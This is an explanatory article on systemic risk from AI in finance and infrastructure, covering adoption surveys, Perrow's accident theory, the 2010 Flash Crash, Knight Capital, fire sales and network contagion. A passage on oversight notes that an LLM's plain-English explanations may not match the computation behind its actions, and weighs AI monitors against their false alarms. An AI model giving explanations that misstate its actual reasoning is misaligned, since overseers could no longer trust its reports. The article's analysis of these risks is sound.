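# Systemic risk from AI in finance and critical infrastructure

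## Systemic risk and the uses of AI in finance and infrastructure

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in part of a network impairs the service the whole network provides. In finance, banks, funds, insurers, exchanges and payment systems form a network that moves money, lends it and sets prices. A power grid is also a network, in which generators, lines and control rooms together keep the electricity on. Artificial intelligence (AI) entered finance as statistical software for scoring loan applications, and recently has also included systems that read documents, write code and take some actions without a person's approval. Central banks and economists worry about AI in finance because a mistake that one firm could absorb may do far more harm when many firms make it together, or when one firm's reaction sets off the next firm's.

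A single firm can fail without disrupting the wider system. When a small bank goes under on bad loans, its shareholders lose their money, a deposit insurer repays its customers, and they open accounts elsewhere. Payments carry on. Conversely, a software fault that stops card payments for a day can take a service away from everybody while every bank in the country stays solvent. Protections against insolvency do little in that case. In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden named two such protections, deposit insurance and debt that regulators can write down to keep a large bank running. She asked whether cyber failures call for something similar, such as a way for one institution to take over another's basic functions.

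*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) was written for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. It sorts the sources of systemic risk into five groups. First, banks owe depositors cash on demand but hold loans they cannot quickly sell, so frightened depositors can bring down a bank that would have survived if they had waited. Second, many institutions hold the same kind of asset or rely on the same kind of funding. Third, institutions owe one another money, directly and through third parties, and may not know how much of their exposure traces back to one weak firm. Fourth, some services, such as retail payments through Visa and Mastercard, have so few suppliers that nobody can replace one that fails. Fifth, debt makes the other problems worse, because a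 firm that borrowed heavily to buy assets may have to sell them when prices fall.

Institutions can fail together because of a common shock, in which one cause hits many of them at once, or through contagion, in which one institution's failure spreads to others through the links between them. Calculating the risk from a common shock depends on how strongly failures correlate, while calculating the risk from contagion depends on who owes what to whom. One event can involve both. If a large bank at the centre of a network gets into trouble, all the smaller banks that lent to it have the same exposure, and the loss reaches each of them through its own loan.

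### Who bears the cost

Systemic risk is an externality, the economist's word for a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A made-up bank shows how this works. Its owners have put in 100 million, and its managers are considering a trade that earns 10 million with probability 95% and loses 300 million with probability 5%. Because of limited liability, the owners cannot lose more than the 100 million they put in. For them the trade is worth

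0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5 million,

so the bank makes it. The other 200 million of the loss lands on whoever lent to the bank, or on the fund that insures its deposits. With that included, the trade is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5.5 million.

If the bank's collapse costs other firms another 200 million, through frozen payments and falling prices, the value to society as a whole is −15.5 million.

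To make up for a 5% chance of losing 200 million, lenders who understood the trade would want about 10.5 million in extra interest whenever it succeeds, which is more than it earns. Insured depositors have no reason to ask for that. Cecchetti and colleagues attribute the problem to public safety nets (deposit insurance, emergency lending by central banks, implicit government guarantees), which combine with limited liability to push risk-taking past the level that is best for society. But even perfectly informed lenders would charge only for their own losses. The bank would still not pay for the 200 million in losses that fall on third parties, which are what make the risk systemic.

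Let x be the amount of risk a firm takes, B(x) its gain, C(x) the cost it bears itself and E(x) the cost to everyone else. The firm adds risk until the gain from a little more equals the added cost to itself, B′(x) = C′(x). The best level for society is where B′(x) = C′(x) + E′(x), which is at a lower x as long as extra risk harms others.

The choice of an AI system can create the same kind of externality. A lender that buys the most accurate credit model on the market benefits from its accuracy. But if its competitors buy the same model, all of them may misjudge the same borrowers in the same month, and no lender accounts for that shared risk when deciding what to buy. The net effect is not obviously bad, because a more accurate model also makes each lender less likely to fail, which benefits the others. The externality argument therefore explains why firms would ignore the joint risk, but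 not how large it is.

### The kinds of AI and what they do

This section covers the risk that comes from how AI systems behave once banks, traders and grid operators rely on them. A slump in the shares of AI companies is a separate risk that depends on valuations and debt, and it could hurt even a bank that had never used an AI model. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), for example, examines a scenario in which US shares fall by 45% over six quarters.

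Predictive models are the most established kind. They use patterns in past data to assign a number to each new case. In lending, the number is the probability that an applicant will default. In payments, it is a fraud score, and the bank holds back transactions that score too high. Grid operators can use these models to forecast the next day's load, since they must match supply to demand at every moment. Many of the models are fairly simple. Among the banks that the European Banking Authority (EBA) surveyed in 2023, the most common types were regression and decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. ECB Banking Supervision (2025), the arm of the European Central Bank (ECB) that oversees large euro area banks, held workshops with 13 banks in 2025, and ten of them used AI to score credit. The supervisors had picked banks that already reported using AI for credit scoring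 or fraud detection, so this proportion cannot be generalized to the rest of the sector.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial, error and reward. One natural use in trading is selling a large block of shares. If the program sells quickly, its own orders push the price down; if it sells slowly, the price may fall for some other reason first. Over many simulated sales, each rewarded according to the money raised, the program learns how to divide and time the order. BCG's *Rebuilding asset management for an AI first world* includes timing and managing market impact among the jobs AI could do in liquid markets, but this is a consultancy's view of what is possible, not evidence of how many trading desks do it. On a grid, the same method could decide when a large battery charges and discharges. The reward would normally count only the firm's own proceeds, so the training objective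 would leave out any harm to the rest of the market or grid.

Large language models (LLMs) are AI models that are trained on vast amounts of text and can reason over written information and instructions. A lender might use one to read a company's accounts and draft the credit memo, a trading desk to summarise a central bank's statement within seconds of its release, and a grid control room to search years of incident logs. Cecchetti and colleagues note that an LLM can answer the same question differently at different times, whereas a conventional program gives the same answer on every run. Payment systems have to produce predictable, legally certain results even under stress, and the Bank of England cites International Monetary Fund work on the tension between this requirement and the variability of LLMs.

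An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders or changing settings, as well as giving answers. Many agents are LLMs with access to other software, which may well include ordinary predictive models, so the categories overlap. A company's agent could check a supplier's invoice, approve it and send the money. The Bank of England describes payments as an area of rapid innovation for such systems, with open questions about who authorised a payment, who is liable for a wrong one, and where the cash comes from to manage failed or reversed transfers. In a grid control room, a predictive model would only warn that a line was about to overload, while an agent would redirect power around it. Cecchetti and colleagues note that the failure of an AI system running an energy grid or telecom network could paralyse digital payments and trading platforms, and so quickly cause a financial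 crisis.

### How many firms use AI

Nearly nine in ten "significant" euro area banks, the ones the ECB supervises directly, use generative AI, which produces text, images or code. ECB president Christine Lagarde gave this figure in a speech on 1 October 2026, *Where AI risks meet* (2026), as The Brussels Times reported. In February, ECB Banking Supervision had put the share of large banks using AI "in some form" at more than 85%, based on its annual data collection. Since generative AI is a form of AI, the share using any AI by October must have been at least as high as Lagarde's figure.

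Banks' use of AI has grown quickly. When the EBA questioned 85 EU banks in spring 2023, most were neither using AI for the purposes on its list nor planning to in the short term, and very few reported any form of language processing. The EBA and ECB samples differ, so the growth rate is uncertain, but sampling differences could not plausibly explain so wide a gap.

The ECB figures don't measure how much each bank relies on AI. A bank whose lawyers draft letters with a chatbot counts toward the "nine in ten" just as a bank that uses AI to decide loans does.

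The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey, run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in which 75% of the firms surveyed used AI, up from 58% in 2022. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include LLMs, made up 17% of the uses. According to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, the survey covered 118 firms from across the financial sector, and nearly half of those using AI said they only partly understood their AI systems. The Bank and the FCA have since carried out a fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), so the 2024 figures are not the latest.

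Insurers were behind the banks in using AI. Half of those that answered the EU insurance regulator's 2024 survey used it in non-life business, and 24% in life insurance. The best recent source on asset managers, the firms that invest other people's money, is a survey of 131 managers worldwide that the consultancy Mercer ran in February and March 2026. Wealth Professional's *Most asset managers are using AI* reports that 55% had AI in the investment process of at least one strategy, 27% were running pilots, and 18% had none. Only 8% reported measurably better returns, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Mercer finds AI now used by majority of asset managers*. Similarly, the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, found that the few funds that advertise their use of AI have done no better or worse than their peers.

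These surveys cover finance and did not include grid operators. Among EU companies outside finance, 13% reported using some form of AI in 2024, up from 8% in 2023. This is the closest broad figure, but it is a weak proxy because it covers shops and factories as well as utilities. Claims about AI in infrastructure therefore rest much more on what the systems could do than on counts of who uses them.

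### How much of it acts alone

The available figures suggest that financial firms have given AI very little autonomy. In Mercer's survey of 131 firms, 5% of managers, or six or seven, had given AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. Lagarde used the 5% figure in her October speech and, according to ECO's *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial* (2026), acknowledged that it may rise. On the 2024 UK survey, The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Of that group, 24%, or about 13% of all uses, were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system decided routine matters and left critical or ambiguous ones to a person. Only 2% of uses were fully autonomous, and most uses were of low importance to the firm.

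The Bank of England judged in July 2026 that trading firms, too, were using more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk work. It expects this to change if the systems start to beat conventional models in tests, because firms might then use them directly in trading and portfolio decisions. Breeden said in June that the change could come quickly.

There are already signs of a move towards AI agents. The firm Evident tracks every AI use that 50 large banks announce publicly, and its *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026) classed 31% of the new ones in the first quarter of 2026 as agentic, up from 15% in the previous quarter. Announcements are a poor measure of what runs in production, since banks choose what to publicise and agents are fashionable, but fashion alone is unlikely to explain a doubling in one quarter. The trade association techUK has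 members to promote, but its *Agents of Change* (2026) makes a specific claim, that agents detecting fraud in live contact centres are working systems and no longer pilots.

The 5% is less reassuring than it sounds, for two reasons. First, ordinary algorithmic trading programs, which follow coded rules and execute thousands of times faster than a person could, already place orders with nobody approving each one, and a manager may well not count them when answering a survey about AI. A low figure for autonomous AI therefore does not mean that people are approving each trade. Second, Mercer counted firms, which does not show what share of trading such systems direct. Six or seven managers could together be running a trivial sum or a very large one. The share of trading would matter most for systemic risk, because prices respond to the size and timing of orders.

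## Tight coupling and interactive complexity

A mistaken trade or payment does more damage when nobody has time to stop it or nobody can tell what else it has affected. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents on these two problems after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) sorted systems by how tightly their steps follow one another and how their parts interact.

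Tight coupling means that steps follow one another so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene between them. According to Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, operators of tightly coupled systems cannot delay a step or change the order, only one method will reach the goal, and substitutes exist only where designers provided them. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly see. It is common where subsystems share connections, where feedback loops run between parts, and where operators depend on indirect readings. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another is complex because a fault in either process can upset the other. Perrow calls the opposite "linear", as on an assembly line, where a failure in the middle will not combine in some surprising way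 with a failure near the end.

Together the two properties give four kinds of system:

| | Linear | Interactively complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Dams: the cause of a failure is plain, but nobody can contain the damage | Nuclear plants, chemical plants: operators can neither see what is happening nor hold it up |
| Loosely coupled | Assembly lines: failures are easy to understand, and there is time to fix them | Universities: surprises are common, but a dean can replace a teacher or take back a bad decision |

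Perrow put banking and financial systems among those that are both complex and tightly coupled.

At Three Mile Island, four things failed. Three of the failures had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any of them alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made things worse, and more than half of the core melted.

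Perrow called this a system accident, and thought such accidents would eventually happen in any system that is both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, nobody can foresee every combination of small failures, and tight coupling lets a bad combination spread before anyone understands it. For example, a system with 50 parts has 1,225 possible pairs of failures but 230,300 possible sets of four. Testing one set of four every hour around the clock would take about 26 years. Most of those sets would be harmless, but nobody knows in advance which ones are not.

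Perrow called these accidents "normal" because he considered them inherent in the system, though he expected them to be rare. Most accidents are ordinary, preventable component failures. He put Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* disaster and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in this group, so his theory covers far fewer disasters than the book's title suggests. Even Three Mile Island may be a mixed case. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes a plant where staff had handled years of minor anomalies with improvised workarounds that became standard practice. This fits Perrow's observation that three of the four failures had happened before.

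### When safety devices cause accidents

Engineers usually respond to an accident by adding a safeguard. Perrow argued that this can backfire, because a safeguard is one more part that can interact with the others. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant.

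Suppose that a system has a probability h of a serious accident each year, that a new device would prevent a share d of those accidents, and that the device causes a new accident with probability c. The device makes the system safer only if

d × h > c.

If the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, a device that stops 90% of accidents makes the system safer only if its own chance of causing one is below 0.9 in 1,000. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 100,000, that limit is a hundred times lower. So the safer a system already is, the less harm a new safeguard can do before it outweighs the benefit, and the longer it takes to learn from experience whether it helps.

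Dulac and colleagues accept this argument about backup devices but think Perrow's conclusion was too pessimistic, since engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen the coupling. Perrow did recommend such redesign, with some loss of efficiency. How often it is practical remains in dispute.

### The reply from high-reliability research

Some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied them, partly in reaction to Perrow, as Dietterich (2018) recounts in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control, utility grid management and firefighting teams. They attributed the good record to leaders who gave safety the same priority as performance, a culture of reliability, constant learning from near misses, and plenty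 of redundancy. They also thought such organisations could be centralised and decentralised at once. Perrow doubted this, because tight coupling calls for fast decisions from the top, where someone can see the whole system, while complexity calls for decisions by the people closest to the fault.

Perrow's answer relied on the political scientist Scott Sagan, who had tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system and found that high-reliability theory explained them less well. Training was often ineffective, organisations did not learn from accidents, and production pressure and the interests of particular groups took priority over safety.

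Dulac and colleagues make the more damaging objection that the high-reliability researchers studied the wrong systems. Air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling. Controllers keep aircraft far apart, so there is time to correct a mistake, and they divide the sky into sectors that barely interact. In peacetime an aircraft carrier can delay or divert its planes. If the objection is right, the good safety records are weak evidence about systems that really are both complex and tightly coupled, and they support Perrow's advice to build in slack.

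Perrow's theory is hard to disprove because a prediction of rare but inevitable accidents is compatible with almost any number of safe years. Still, Perrow did learn from the date change to 2000, when many computers failed but the failures stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and many others had thought.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour on 6 May 2010. The programs in this crash and in the Knight Capital failure two years later followed rules that people had written, and neither event involved modern AI.

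Markets were already nervous about Greece that day. By 2:00 p.m. Eastern time the Dow Jones index was down about 1.5%, according to the Senate testimony of Schapiro (2010), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of share trading. At 2:32 a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold, according to the joint report of the SEC and the futures regulator, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

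Much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold anything for long. They bought the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that in one 14-second stretch they traded 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. All of these trades counted towards the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

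A simplified model shows the effect. Let b be the number of contracts that others would trade in a minute anyway, and m the number of trades that follow from each contract the program sells, including the first sale. At a steady pace the program sells

s = 0.09 × (b + m × s), so s = 0.09 × b / (1 − 0.09 × m).

If buyers keep the contracts they buy, m is 1 and the program sells about 10% of b each minute. If each contract changes hands five times, m is 5 and the program sells about 16%. When m is above 11, sales grow every minute until the order runs out. Nobody has measured m for that afternoon, but selling under a rule that looked cautious could clearly speed up without any new long-term buyers.

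Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts net, while those adding to them bought about 50,000, leaving a gap of about 30,000. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than about 6,000. Most of the rest went to traders who bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

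By 2:45:28 buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. The E-mini had lost 5% in four and a half minutes, according to the official report as quoted by Drum (2010). An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It was built to interrupt cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to trade once the price reaches a set level. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through, and an auction then set the reopening price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and began to rise. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had started.

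CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with letting buyers return. It was praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports the claim. At 2:45 the fund's program still had more than half of its order left, and it kept selling until 2:51 while prices rose, so the recovery did not depend on the seller stopping. A single event can't rule out that buyers would have returned at those prices without the pause. The pause covered only the futures, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades in over 300 individual securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

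None of the programs had to malfunction for this to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, notes that accidents can occur without any individual component failing.

The links between markets may also have been absorbing the shock. Menkveld and Yueshen, in a different paper called *The Flash Crash*, offer suggestive evidence that trading between markets broke down, leaving the seller dependent on buyers in the futures market. On that account, the crash got worse when the link failed.

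*What (If Anything) is Wrong with High-Frequency Trading?* argues that flash crashes are a minor systemic risk because prices have always rebounded within minutes, which it attributes to people being able to tell a malfunction from bad economic news. That explanation fits the 2010 crash, but a crash that began during a real banking scare would be much harder to recognise as a malfunction. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that regulators' advisers similarly worried that the five-second trading pause, which had worked on 6 May, might be too short if major news hit.

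### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces its failure to a function called Power Peg, which split large customer orders into small ones. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the old code.

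In July 2012 Knight prepared new software for a New York Stock Exchange program starting on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them. Before the open, Knight had received customer orders with the reused flag, which it meant to send to the opening auction. On the eighth server these orders started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending orders. It sent millions of them from 212 customer orders, and over about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had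 not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

Senior staff saw positions building up in an internal account right at the open. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to anything that could block orders. Positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute that morning, a pace that would have taken the account past its limit in about a second. The system kept trading while engineers looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off Power Peg on those too.

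Like Three Mile Island, the Knight failure required four conditions that were harmless separately: the abandoned code, the moved counter, the reused flag and the missed server. In Perrow's purest cases nobody does anything seriously wrong, but the SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have caught Knight's mistake. Complexity then made the failure hard to diagnose, and tight coupling increased the losses.

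The Flash Crash was over in less than Knight's 45 minutes, and the pause worked without anyone needing to understand the crash. Knight's staff also had an hour and a half of warnings, but they spent much of their time trying to work out what was wrong while orders kept flowing. Slack therefore depends on having a way to stop before the problem is diagnosed, as well as on the time available.

The damage also extended beyond Knight. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%, so other investors bought and sold at distorted prices. An order limit at one firm would have prevented that, but not the Flash Crash, where the trouble came from how firms' programs reacted to each other. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* criticises regulators for often assuming a straight causal path from a single firm's fault to market instability, which fits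 the Knight case but not the Flash Crash.

### Whether AI raises both

The case for expecting AI to make accidents more likely follows directly from Perrow's theory. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), on AI and autonomous systems in nuclear forces, argues that automation can tighten coupling by removing the time, visibility and opportunity that people need to intervene. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that giving AI components a broader role makes a system harder to understand, and so makes normal accidents more likely. Both arguments are deduced from the theory, not based on measured accident rates. They hold only if AI acts faster than people can review, reasons in ways that are hard to inspect, or joins tasks that used to be separate.

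Speed is the easiest of these to support. If an agent takes 30 actions a minute and a person needs two minutes to review each one, checking them all takes 60 people. Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action. Yet trading programs were already too fast for people in 2010, and an LLM that reasons before each order is slower than those programs. AI probably adds little speed to the E-mini market, but it could add a lot where people still set the pace, such as in lending and in trading assets that rarely change hands. Adrian (2026), in the speech *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, warned central bankers that speed and automation may spread to such markets, where circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well. This has not yet happened on a large scale, since firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work.

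Being able to inspect a system's code helps less in an accident than it might seem. Any of Knight's engineers could have read Power Peg, which was ordinary code, but they did not identify it in time. Operators need to be able to find out what the system is doing in the minutes they have. An LLM's plain-English explanations ought to help, but they may not match the computation that produced the action. Adrian wants supervisors to understand enough to judge a firm's controls and resilience, rather than to have perfect transparency in every model. He thinks agents that make their own decisions could make even that limited understanding difficult.

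AI could most plausibly add complexity by linking separate tasks. Breeden describes agents that chain together sequences of actions on their own. A company's agent might read e-mail, approve invoices, move cash between accounts and buy foreign currency. A forged invoice could then lead to a currency trade, a connection no designer planned. Firms could prevent much of this by giving each agent narrow permissions, so the added complexity is not inherent in the technology. But the agent is useful largely because it can do all four jobs, and Perrow found that designers often accept complex interactions for the sake of efficiency.

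The best objection to this argument is that AI can also give people more time to respond. Adrian expects it to help firms spot fraud, unusual behaviour by employees and weaknesses in their cyber defences. At Knight, a system that read every internal message could have raised the alarm at 8:01, 89 minutes before the first bad trade. AI might also ease the conflict between central and local control, because software can watch thousands of small signals and the whole system at once, which no human manager can do.

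However, AI monitors can raise many false alarms. Suppose that a firm's computers produce 10,000 messages a day, one of which signals a real fault, and that an AI monitor catches the fault but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff then get about 100 false alarms for each real one. If a person has to check them all, much of the time gained is lost. If the monitor can halt trading by itself, most of its halts will be needless, and at a broker of Knight's size each one would disrupt other firms too. The monitor should do much better on obvious, repeated warnings like Knight's 97 identical e-mails, but a one-line rule would have caught those in 2012 without AI.

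## How losses spread from one institution to another

Banks can pass losses to one another through the loans between them and through the prices of assets that several of them hold. If bank A collapses owing bank B 5 million, B loses up to 5 million. If B loses all of it and has only 4 million in equity, the part of its assets that its owners financed, B fails too, and its own lenders lose money. Prices can spread losses even between banks that have no contract with each other. When one bank sells an asset in a hurry, the price drops, and everyone else who holds the asset is poorer. If the drop forces some of them to sell as well, the result is a fire sale.

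### A fire sale in numbers

Suppose that ten banks each hold 100 of the same bond, financed by 95 of debt and 5 of equity. Each aims to keep its assets at 20 times its equity (its leverage target). If the bond's price falls by 1%, each bank's bonds are worth 99, it still owes 95, and its equity is down to 4. At 20 times equity it can hold only 80 of bonds, so it sells 19 and uses the money to repay debt.

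The sale is 19 times the loss. Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2014), in *Vulnerable Banks*, give the general rule for a bank that returns to its target:

sales = assets × (debt / equity) × percentage loss,

which here is 100 × 19 × 1% = 19.

The ten banks sell a total of 190. The next round depends on the price impact, meaning how far a given amount of selling lowers the price. If 100 units of sales lower the price by 0.5%, then 190 lower it by 0.95%. Each bank loses 0.76 on the 80 it has left, its equity falls to 3.24, and it sells another 14.4. Total sales fall from 190 to 144. If 100 units lower the price by 1%, the second fall is 1.9%, each bank loses 1.52 and sells 28.9, and total sales rise to 289.

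| | 100 sold lowers the price 0.5% | 100 sold lowers the price 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in round 1 | 190 | 190 |
| Round 2 | 144 | 289 |
| Round 3 | 89 | 272 |
| Round 4 | 47 | 108 |
| Round 5 | 22 | 20 |
| Equity left at each bank, from 5 | 2.31 | 0.36 |
| Total fall in price | 3.5% | 9.5% |

The severe cascade dies down after the second round only because the banks are running out of bonds. By the end, they have sold more than 90% of their holdings. Doubling the price impact more than triples the damage that the selling adds to the initial 1% fall.

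If nobody had sold, each bank would have lost only 1, but no single bank's sales cause much of the damage. In the mild case, one bank's sales of 19 lower the price by about 0.1%. The bank loses less than 0.1 on its remaining bonds, and the other nine lose about 0.7 in total. The same externality arises here even though every bank is following a cautious rule.

*Systemic-risk-efficient asset allocation* (2018) describes selling all the way back to the starting leverage as probably more drastic than what real banks do. In its milder scenario, banks sell only when their assets exceed 33 times equity, a limit based on international banking rules. After the 1% fall, the ten banks would be at about 25 times equity, so none would sell until the price had fallen by just over 2% in total.

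Some firms do behave more like the first rule. In *Liquidity and leverage*, Adrian and Shin (2010) found that leverage rises in good times and falls in bad ones at intermediaries that value their assets at current market prices. A firm whose leverage falls in bad times sells even more than a fixed target would require. But as Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge, banks hold most loans until the borrower repays, and accounting rules let them recognise losses on those loans slowly, so the example fits a trading business better than a mortgage lender.

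Greenwood and colleagues applied their model to European banks' holdings of government bonds during the debt crisis of 2010–2011. The banks they estimated to be most vulnerable to other banks' selling tended to lose more equity value in those years. This is some evidence for the model, but it does not show that fire sales caused the losses, since the same banks may simply have owned more of the troubled bonds.

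### The branching ratio

The two columns of the table differ because in one each sale causes less than one further sale, and in the other it causes more. The branching ratio, n, measures this. For bank failures, n is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One failure causes n more, those cause n² more, and so on, so the average total, counting the first, is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1 / (1 − n), when n is below 1.

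At n = 0.5 the total is 2, and at n = 0.9 it is 10. When n is above 1, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can continue until no institutions are left to fail. The same arithmetic describes other cascades, such as overloaded power lines that trip one after another.

A small rise in n, the average number of further failures each failure directly causes, matters far more when n is already high. Raising n from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the average total number of failures from 2 to 2.2, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the total from 10 to 20. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for independent rare events, then at n = 0.9 about 41% of first failures cause no others, and a few very large cascades make up most of the average. A run of isolated failures is therefore weak evidence that n is low.

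In the fire sale, n is the ratio of one round's sales to the previous round's:

n = price fall per unit sold × (debt / equity) × total bonds the banks still hold.

After the first round the banks hold 800, so n is 0.00005 × 19 × 800 = 0.76 in the mild case and 1.52 in the severe one. It would be 1 if selling 100 units lowered the price by about 0.66%. As the banks sell, they have fewer bonds left to lose money on, so n falls. Actual sales in the mild case therefore come to about 510, rather than the roughly 790 given by 190 / (1 − 0.76).

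Nobody has enough bank failures to estimate n directly, but researchers have estimated it for price changes, which are plentiful. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the 2010 Flash Crash. They used a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes another more likely. The rate of price changes at time t is

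λ(t) = μ + Σ h(t − tᵢ),

where μ is the rate that outside news would cause, and h is the extra rate that each past change, at time tᵢ, still adds. The branching ratio is the area under h.

Filimonov and Sornette estimated n, the share of price changes triggered by earlier price changes rather than by outside news. Their estimate rose from about 0.3 in 1998–2000 to between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, as automated trading grew. It peaked at 0.95 during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, but did not change noticeably on 27 April, when a cut in Greece's credit rating caused a similar fall in prices. They suggest that n could warn of a coming crash, since it had already risen above its usual range by about 2:30 p.m. on 6 May. But they defined that range so that about one reading in twenty exceeds it, which would mean many false alarms.

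Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, dispute the rise. Using the same contract but allowing for slower reactions, they found that n stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. Filimonov and Sornette had used windows of 10 to 30 minutes, and in 1998 many reactions took longer than that. To check this explanation, Hardiman and colleagues generated artificial data in which n was always 1, shortened the reaction times year by year to match the real market, and applied the earlier method. The estimated n rose, much as it had in the original result. Estimates can also be too high, as *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) shows. When it mixes data in which no event triggers any other, the standard calculation still puts n close to 1.

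Both camps agree that reactions became faster. It is unresolved whether automation also increased endogenous risk, in which price moves trigger further price moves. Even an n near 1 for price changes would not mean that banks were close to collapse, because most of those changes are tiny.

### Why dense networks are robust yet fragile

More loans between banks could make the system safer, because each loss is split among more lenders, or more dangerous, because each failure reaches more of them. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) showed that both can be true of the same network. Gai and Kapadia simulated 1,000 randomly linked banks, each with 20% of its assets in loans to other banks and equity worth 4% of its assets. They wiped out one bank's outside assets, assumed that its lenders got nothing back, and tracked the failures that followed.

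A bank with assets of 100 and equity of 4 has lent 20, split equally among four borrowers. If one borrower defaults and repays nothing, the bank loses 5, which is more than its equity. If the bank had split the same lending among eight borrowers, it would lose 2.5 on each default, so it would survive one default but not two.

Contagion can spread through a banking system when each failing bank has, on average, more than one lender that its default alone would cause to fail. This average is the network's branching ratio. The risk is high when banks have a moderate number of links, because a failure reaches very few banks in a sparse network, and very few lenders are vulnerable to a single default in a dense one. In simulated networks of 1,000 banks with an average of three to four borrowers each, about 80% of initial failures brought down more than 5% of the system. When the average was above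 eight, this happened in at most five of every 1,000 trials, but each time all 1,000 banks failed, because once a cascade starts in a dense network, banks that survived one default soon face a second.

Gai and Kapadia called financial systems "robust-yet-fragile". In the 2010 version of their paper, they added that the system's having absorbed fairly large shocks before 2007 should not have been taken as a reliable guide to the future.

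Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, reached a related result with a different cause. In Gai and Kapadia's simulations, shocks of the same size have very different effects depending on where they land. For Acemoglu and colleagues, the size of the shock matters most. If N banks each earn a in a normal year and owe v to depositors and others who must be paid first, the critical loss is

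ε* = N × (a − v),

which is all the spare cash in the system.

Suppose ten banks each have spare cash of 1, so ε* is 10. They owe one another large sums and recover nothing by selling long-term assets early. One bank then suffers a loss.

| Who lends to whom | Banks failing after a loss of 8 | Banks failing after a loss of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| A ring, each bank lending to one other | 7 | 10 |
| Every bank lends to every other | 1 | 10 |
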